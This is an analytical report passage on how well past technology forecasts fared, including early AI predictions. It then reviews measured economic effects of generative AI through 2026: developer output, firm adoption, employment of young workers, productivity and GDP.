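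If the story is right, the consultants based their forecast on the mobile phones of the time, which were heavy, expensive to use and quick to run out of battery. Weight, price and battery life all improved together, and each new customer made a phone more useful to everyone else. Most people in 1983 had no reason to want a phone they couldn't lift comfortably, so AT&T would have learned very little about demand in 2000 by asking them about their plans.

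### Which of these obstacles could stop AI

Most of the stalls had more than one cause, but each cause has a case where it mattered most.

| Obstacle | Clearest case | Closest equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical limits | Drag and noise above the speed of sound | Heat and electricity in data centres |
| Cost | Nuclear power stations | Computing power that developers buy years before it earns anything |
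| Safety and regulation | Driverless cars | Work where rare mistakes do serious harm |
| Weak demand | Astronauts after Apollo | Investment that depends on a race between companies or countries |
| Tasks left for people | Radiology | Physical work, judgement and legal responsibility |

Physical limits seem unlikely to keep AI below human-level ability, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Today's chips are much less efficient, so electricity could still slow developers down by making better AI more expensive, as drag did with faster aircraft. Customers might then settle for the cheaper version.

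The cost of using AI looks more like that of solar power than that of nuclear power. Manufacturers have made billions of solar panels, and each doubling of production has cut the price by about 20%. World solar capacity doubled more than six times between 2009 and 2024. Concorde's production doubled only four times, from the first aircraft to the 16th. Developers can copy a trained AI model millions of times, and fixing a fault once fixes it for every user. Training is closer to nuclear power, because companies order computing power before they know their revenue. A rise in interest rates could hurt them much as it hurt utilities in 1974.

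Safety concerns will slow AI more in hospitals than in programming, where mistakes are easier to find. An accident in one place can also lead to restrictions elsewhere, as the one at Three Mile Island did. Governments could respond to a serious AI accident with rules for every kind of model.

Weak demand seems a less likely obstacle for AI as a whole. Apollo's only customer was the American government, which lost interest once it had what it wanted. AI companies already sell to businesses and households around the world. But some of the spending on the most advanced models rests on the belief that a rival will otherwise build them first, and such spending can fall quickly, as NASA's did.

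Tasks that still need people are the most likely obstacle over the next decade, and in growth models even a few of them can hold back output substantially. They may also be the least permanent obstacle. Unlike a physical limit such as the speed of sound, they can change as the technology improves, because a better AI model may be able to do the task that stopped the last one. An occupation could therefore look like radiology for years and then change quickly.

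AI also differs from these technologies because it has many uses. Nuclear reactors mainly produced electricity, which coal and gas plants could also supply. A stall in one use of AI, such as driverless cars, has no direct effect on others, such as programming or translation. AI as a whole would level off only if something affected most of its uses at once, such as an end to improvements in capability, a financial crash or very broad regulation.

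### Why famous cases mislead

People remember nuclear power and Concorde, which fell far short of their forecasts, and solar power and mobile phones, which far exceeded theirs, because the forecasts were so wrong. Suppose that out of 100 technologies, 10 fall far short of their forecasts, 10 far exceed them and 80 do about as well as expected. A writer who picks only the 20 most surprising cases would wrongly conclude that half of all technologies stall, the other half boom, and forecasts are never right.

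Whether a technology beat its forecast can also depend on which forecast a writer chooses. Goodman and Krymm list successive forecasts of what American nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The forecast was 40 GW in 1962, rose to 151 GW by 1971 and fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the oldest forecast was the most accurate. Nuclear power beat that forecast but fell far short of the later two. Market estimates for the American supersonic airliner likewise ranged from 25 aircraft to more than 800.

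Whether a technology appears to have stalled also depends on the end date chosen. Driverless cars were a well-known failure in 2021 but a growing business in 2026. Human flights to the Moon seemed to have ended for good, but they resumed after 53 years.

Sceptics about AI tend to cite nuclear power, which stalled, and enthusiasts cite solar panels, which beat their forecasts. Each example shows that such an outcome is possible and how it can happen, but not how likely it is. Estimating that likelihood requires choosing a set of forecasts before looking at how they turned out.

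## How past technology forecasts scored

Some researchers have collected every forecast they could find from a period, a book or an author's work, and scored them all by the same rule. In most of these collections, between a third and a half of the forecasts came true. Forecasts of a technology's effects on society or the economy usually did worse than forecasts of the technology itself.

### Machines and their effects

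Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half succeeded, even counting those still in the process of coming true. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of technological change, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

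A more recent collection shows the same gap between forecasts of machines and forecasts of their effects. Arb Research, a consultancy, gathered predictions from about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three leading mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers. It separated predictions of what technology could do from those of how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table uses counts from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead, and leaves out those that Arb found ambiguous.

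| Writer | Correct about technology | Correct about its effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

Clarke made about 70% of these predictions, so the totals mostly reflect his record, but all three writers did worse at predicting effects. The grades for *AI 2027* so far show the same pattern.

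Part of the gap would exist even if forecasters understood society very well, because a machine that nobody builds has no effects. If engineers built half of the machines that forecasters expected, and the forecasters were right about the effects of 70% of those, only 35% of their predictions about effects would come true (0.5 × 0.7). Arb's counts can't separate predictions that failed because nobody built the machine from those that failed because people used it in unexpected ways, as happened with the telegraph. A forecast about an existing AI system can't fail for the first reason, so it may do better than this record suggests.

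### Why computing forecasts did better

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the innovation had arrived, a 3 meant it might still arrive, and a 4 or 5 meant the forecast was wrong. Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate.

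*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts it evaluated passed. Averaging the experts' scores could hide a lot of disagreement. If four experts gave a forecast a 1 and four gave it a 3, it passed, although half the panel thought the innovation hadn't arrived.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated were human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

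The economist John Kay had noticed the same difference at the end of the 1990s. In *The future is not what it used to be*, he found a version of the Hudson Institute's list surprisingly accurate about electronics but mostly wrong about transport, energy and daily life. He suggested that one extraordinary industry had led people to exaggerate how fast everything else was changing. He also wrote that American productivity growth had not picked up, although the computer boom was raising it at the time.

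AI is a computing technology, so the 80% score for computing is encouraging for forecasts of AI capability. But many of AI's largest predicted effects are in medicine, transport and energy, where Kahn and Wiener did much worse. Some of their computing forecasts were also easy to satisfy. They could be right that businesses would use computers everywhere without foreseeing the personal computer. Kay notes that the Hudson Institute expected terminals connected to a giant central machine.

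### Which methods and subjects did best

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, collected 761 usable forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations projections, NASA studies and *The Year 2000*. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435 of them.

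A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, any date from 1997 to 2003 counted. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. By these rules, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

| Method | Successful forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Extrapolation of measured trends | 38 of 80 (48%) |
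| Trends judged without much data | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 (16%) |

The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The ranking depends heavily on a few documents, so it supports extrapolating AI trends less than it first appears to. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study. Half of the successful trend extrapolations came from one NASA report, *Outlook for Space*. Without that report, the success rate for extrapolation falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

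| Subject | Successful forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Population | 56 of 135 (41%) |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Technology | 47 of 128 (37%) |
| Energy | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Environment | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Economy | 17 of 91 (19%) |

Economic forecasts did worst. Mullins suggests that weaker methods may be part of the reason, but the choice of method explains almost none of the shortfall. About 53% of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, 37% from models and 10% from measured trends. If each method had succeeded at its usual rate (30%, 38% and 48% respectively), about 35% of these forecasts would have come true. A shared wrong assumption about growth is a more plausible explanation, because it could make dozens of forecasts fail at once. Many of the documents date from the 1960s and 1970s, before it was clear how long the slowdown in growth would last.

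Mullins also found that forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ten-year forecasts (34%). This is partly because the scoring rule gave a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window in which to come true, and a ten-year forecast only six years.

Among forecasts of events that eventually happened, the predicted date was too early about as often as it was too late. This comparison leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the prediction. In the main statistical analysis, only 236 of 423 forecasts had a date to compare. The result is therefore compatible with Muehlhauser's impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists judge fairly well what will be possible but often expect it too soon.

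Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Expert opinion scored 17% in the same test, which showed only that experts were not significantly worse than guessing. This contradicts Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find the 21% benchmark convincing.

### Whether half right is good enough

Karnofsky commissioned Arb's report to answer an objection to his view that AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, including those who didn't become famous for being right. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein suited this question because people admired them for their stories rather than their forecasts.

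In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is impressed by how specific some of the correct predictions were. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

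Arb's staff also rated how surprising each prediction would have been when the author made it. Of the more surprising ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Karnofsky argues that forecasters of transformative AI work much harder than these writers did, since they survey researchers, weigh counterarguments and train themselves to judge probabilities. He thinks people should take their forecasts seriously even if they do no better than Asimov.

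A critic of this favourable view started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found far worse results. The business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The critic couldn't score the other five because their predictions were too vague, too few or mostly about years still to come. The critic also found that poor forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject, while better ones knew one field deeply and studied their past mistakes. This comparison is weak because the critic chose the better forecasters from memory.

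More effort may not improve forecasts as much as Karnofsky hopes. Mullins's documents came from governments, international bodies and professional analysts, and 35% of their forecasts succeeded. Arb's three novelists got 44% of their scored predictions right. The scoring rules and questions differed too much for this comparison to prove that the novelists were better, but the figures give no sign that institutions with large staffs have an advantage.

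Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to prepare for transformative AI but a much weaker reason to expect it. The forecast is about an effect on society, and even Asimov got only about a third of his forecasts of that kind right. Predicting a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution is also much bolder than predicting a telephone with a screen.

### How Kurzweil's predictions earn 86% or 7%

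Kurzweil predicts the future by extending exponential trends, and applies the envelope argument about successive S-curves to nearly everything. He also thinks growth is faster than exponential, because better technology speeds up further improvement.

This method worked poorly for life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Someone who gained more than a year of remaining life each year could in principle live indefinitely. But American life expectancy had been rising by only about 0.2 years annually. World life expectancy was rising by about 0.3, largely because of a one-time reduction in early deaths in poorer countries. Over the following decade, American life expectancy rose by less than two years.

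The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis popularised the claim that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were correct. The 86% is made up of 115 predictions, out of 147, that came true and 12 that were wrong by a year or two. Diamandis linked to a Wikipedia list of the predictions, and a critic who checked that list found 7% correct. The two counts may not cover exactly the same predictions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

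A forecast's score depends heavily on whether the technology has to be common or merely exist. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 succeeded because someone had developed one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace failed. If a futurist writes only that "we will have flying cars", a generous scorer can count the forecast as correct and a strict one can count it as wrong. A generous scorer can also accept a prototype that is a few years late.

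Other reviews of Kurzweil fall between the two extremes. Karnofsky describes a 2013 project that scored his 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A 2020 follow-up scored his predictions for 2019 and found that 52% were plainly false, and that false and weakly false predictions outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

Heinlein's record is just as disputed. In *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, John C. Wright calls Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 bold and mostly accurate, and rejects a 1997 review that found them laughable. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were "at least partly" right, though Wise might have scored Wells much lower.

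Even scorers who try to follow the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used AI models to find and score the predictions in an article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions they found matched ones Arb had found, and seven of those ten got the same score. The models also differed in what they counted as a prediction, and one found between 6 and 17 in the same article over repeated runs.

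### What early AI researchers expected

AI researchers made their most notorious forecasts between 1956 and 1973. Muehlhauser traced many of them to their original sources to find out whether AI forecasters had always been too optimistic.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics considered beautiful. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than he predicted.

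Simon's best-known forecast, made in 1960 and popularized by a 1965 book, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep many jobs. But Simon expected this because of comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work where machines help least, even if machines could do everything. His forecast still implies that machines would be able to do all human work by about 1980, which they couldn't.

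Simon was more perceptive about which jobs would last. He expected people to keep working in rough and changeable surroundings, on some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and in services that depend on personal contact. More than sixty years later, Moll and Imas list similar work that they expect people to keep paying for.

The mathematician I. J. Good also chose dates that proved too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, arriving between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to be improving themselves explosively by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, but none existed by 2004.

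Many researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years and another 32% within 50. The remaining 42% expected it to take longer than that, and they were right, since nobody had built it by 2022. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Popular accounts exaggerate how wild the early AI forecasts were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations. Minsky's undisputed forecast was also too early. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

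After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Some were commercially useful. The computer maker DEC estimated that one was saving it $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser therefore found a much shorter run of failed forecasts than the common complaint that human-level AI has always been twenty years away implies. He also notes that about 70% of the dated forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups, so they were far from independent.

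These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates for human-level AI. They are weaker evidence that it will never arrive, because machines have since done several things that early researchers predicted and many of their contemporaries thought impossible. Progress also continued after the disappointments of the 1970s.

### Vague wording and missing probabilities

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that researchers can learn very little from old forecasts, mainly because of how they were written. A 1964 forecast said a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another said "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had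 to be.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources lacked figures for that year and could define city boundaries differently. Mullins's researchers couldn't determine the outcomes of 43% of the usable forecasts. If predictions of social change are harder to verify than predictions of population or satellite speeds, studies like this one will provide less evidence about the forecasts most relevant to this report.

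A success rate also means little unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can get 95% right by predicting only things that are almost certain to happen. To judge difficulty, researchers would need to know what well-informed people expected at the time, or what a simple extrapolation would have predicted, and they rarely have either.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. Kahn and Wiener came unusually close to giving a number. They listed 100 innovations as very likely and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds between five to one against and five to one in favour, or probabilities of 17% to 83%.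 Muehlhauser therefore infers that they gave each of the 100 innovations a probability above 83%.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows how costly such overconfidence is. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. Lower averages are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 92% chance and 45% arrived, their average was

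0.45 × (1 − 0.92)² + 0.55 × 0.92² ≈ 0.47

Someone who knew nothing and gave every prediction a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener may still have known a great deal about technology, but relying on their stated confidence would have been less accurate than assuming even odds.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on precisely worded political questions, some about events 25 years away. Accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than people often claim. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported that, on the longer forecasts, specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The value of expertise in long-range forecasting may therefore depend on the subject,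 and Tetlock's questions didn't cover how a new technology changes society.

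## What AI has measurably changed so far

By December 2026, researchers had about four years of data on how people and companies use generative AI. They had found large gains in some kinds of individual work and much smaller gains in finished products. Gains in company profits or national productivity were hard to detect.

### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

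A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more, so the company needed ten months to reach its target. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't inflating their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares each developer with others in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with developers who hadn't started using it yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically secure. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

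Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is roughly $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's salary.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure misses many defects.

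The company was an unusually favourable case because it did not limit its engineers' use of AI tools. Even there, output rose by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. A bank that relies on decades-old software might gain much less.

### Where the gain is lost

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

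| Stage of production | Output with AI tools (without = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

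Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing and testing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which is low enough to make the human stages a severe bottleneck. In the bottleneck formula from growth theory, an elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If AI makes half of the work ten times as productive and people spend no more time on the other half, output is multiplied by

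(½ × 10^−3 + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Making AI infinitely productive at the half of the work it does would barely raise output further. But if people moved all their time to the half that AI can't do, output could rise to about 2.5 times its original level. By this rough calculation, a software company would gain far more from reorganising its staff than from an AI that wrote code even faster. Better AI could also help by taking over some of the later stages, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

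Some of the gain also disappears after release. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen. A growing share of the apps found almost no audience. These apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them.

The app stores leave out software that companies write for themselves. The omission may be large, because AI makes such software cheaper. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI.

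### Adoption is rising faster than profits

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". EIG, an American think tank, reports that adoption by that definition rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms count uses such as marketing and finance, rather than to a surge in adoption.

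The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that adoption, measured with the new question, stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most of the firms using AI (57%) still used it in no more than three business functions.

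Some observers thought AI adoption had peaked in 2025, but later surveys mostly show growth. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites a fall in the Census figures for large firms and a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work dropped from 46% in June to 37% in September. Such a large drop in three months probably reflects a change in who answered more than people giving up AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that use rose from 77% to 86% in a year among small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. These businesses aren't typical, but the comparison is between similar groups. Only 15% had fully built AI into their core operations.

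Reported profit gains from AI haven't grown with its use. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organisations using AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet 37% of all respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and only about 6% reported a large effect. 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

AI may have saved companies time or money even where profits are flat. If every accountant in a city can prepare a tax return more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the savings on to their customers through lower prices. People may also overestimate how much time AI saves them, or spend the time they save on work that earns the company nothing.

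Executives see little effect on productivity either. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 89% reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity from 2023 to 2025, and the average gain was 0.29% over the three years. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* points out that this gain, about 0.1% a year, matches Acemoglu's low forecast. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected none at their own firm. The survey ended in January 2026, so it largely missed the period when output rose fastest at the company studied by He and colleagues.

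### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of American workers, to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. It found no sign of job losses across the whole economy up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

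*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that after November 2022, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Together, these changes produce the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

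Critics have offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or adjust for interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

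Other checks are less favourable. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and some of the trends predate the wide use of generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on the choice of method. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That timing slightly weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

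AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Brookings explains that most of this research compares employment trends with estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. This comparison can't show whether a particular employer hired fewer people because of AI.

Surveys of employers have found almost no effect on employment. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey reported no change because of AI, as did 84% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs programme. These results are compatible with the payroll data. If young people in exposed occupations would normally hold 3% of all jobs, a 19% shortfall is about 0.6% of jobs, which many employers would not notice. Employers also tend to expect more cuts than they make. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as reported a year later that it had.

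### Building data centres is not the same as using them

Most of AI's visible boost to GDP so far has come from building and equipping data centres, and that boost may soon fade. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, expects AI's contribution to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

AI investment's boost to growth can fade even if companies don't cut spending, because the boost depends on how fast spending rises. Suppose AI investment goes from 1% of GDP to 2% in one year and to 2.5% the next. It adds about one percentage point to growth in the first year and half a point in the second. If it then stays at 2.5%, the boost ends, even though companies are spending more on AI than ever. Imported chips reduce the boost further, since statisticians subtract imports from GDP.

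Rising share prices have also made investors richer, and Goldman estimates that the resulting extra spending was worth 0.25% of GDP over the past year. But Hatzius says borrowing for AI is partly responsible for a rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates across rich countries.

The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* reports forecasts of 1.9–2.5% growth in 2027, after an expected 2.6% in 2026. Bank of America's economists warn that a collapse in AI investment would make a recession more likely. Such a recession could delay the benefits of AI, but it wouldn't show that the technology had stopped improving.

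Productivity figures are a better guide to what people gain from using AI. The table shows growth in American output per hour outside farming, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
| --- | --- |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% a year |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year |
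| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The headline figure for productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6%, but this is how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. Such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, when output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

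Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade, but the timing makes AI an unlikely main cause. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the start of 2023. A year later, fewer than 5% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. Productivity growth then slowed from 2024 to 2025, while adoption rose. If American firms gained only the 0.1% a year that executives reported, AI would explain about a seventh of the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth since 2019.

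Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no AI effect in TFP either. According to Lichtenberg, he also finds that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Slok concludes that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry. His figures count against a large gain, but "zero" is too strong because changes in prices and demand could easily hide a small one.

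### An industry that may be growing 2,600% a year

Official statistics may also miss much of what AI produces. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper by Anton Korinek and other economists, values the American AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, or less than 1% of GDP. It estimates that this output, adjusted for quality, is growing by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. These figures are from a description of the paper in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

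Most of that growth comes from each dollar buying more. American spending on AI computing rose 143%, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Because newer chips do more work per dollar, computing capacity grew by more than 200%. The economists also adjusted for better algorithms, using the falling price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests, and estimated growth of 2,271% for 2025.

Little of this appears in GDP because prices fall almost as fast as output rises. Suppose customers spend $100 billion on AI one year. The next year they use 27 times as much at a 90% lower price per unit, so they spend $270 billion. The extra output is worth $260 billion at the new prices, but would be worth $2.6 trillion, nearly 9% of American GDP, at the old ones. Customers bought the extra units only after the price fell, so they presumably valued most of them somewhere between the two prices.

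The 2,600% figure is a poor measure of how much better off people are. A company that runs 27 times as many AI queries doesn't get 27 times the benefit if it started with the most useful ones. The figure also depends on test scores, which can rise much faster than an AI's usefulness at work. But the official figures could be significantly too low, because statisticians struggle to measure the price of an AI service whose quality changes every few months.

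A reader of the newsletter objected that GDP already counts everything people buy, and that it shows whether AI is changing the economy or only might do so later. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats AI output as proof of a transformation, but a less convincing defence of the statistics, because inflation-adjusted growth is only as accurate as the price data used to calculate it. For example, American statisticians value software that a company writes for itself mainly by what it cost to make, so if AI halves the cost of a program, the program can count for half as much.

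### Plateau, delay or measurement failure

The weak effects outside individual work have three possible explanations. AI's economic effect may be levelling off early, companies may need more time to reorganise, or the benefits may exist but not show up in the statistics. Each explanation leads to different expectations for data due in 2027.

| Data | Early plateau | Delay | Measurement failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
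| Census adoption rate | Stays near 20% | Keeps rising, with more uses per firm | Keeps rising |
| Firms reporting higher profits from AI | Stay near 37% | Increase, starting with firms that reorganised | Stay near 37% if customers get the benefit |
| Software | Releases stay far behind code, even with better tools | Releases and app use catch up | Companies build much more for their own use |
| US productivity growth | Falls back towards 1.5% a year | Rises well above 2.2% and stays there | Stays near 2% while direct measures of output accelerate |
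| Employment gap for young workers | Stops widening | Widens and may reach older workers | Widens without faster measured productivity growth |

The evidence against an early plateau is strongest in software. Output at the company He and colleagues studied was still rising after nine months of AI use, and Demirer and colleagues found that each new generation of tools added to the gains from earlier ones. But AI is especially well suited to software development, so a plateau remains more plausible in other industries.

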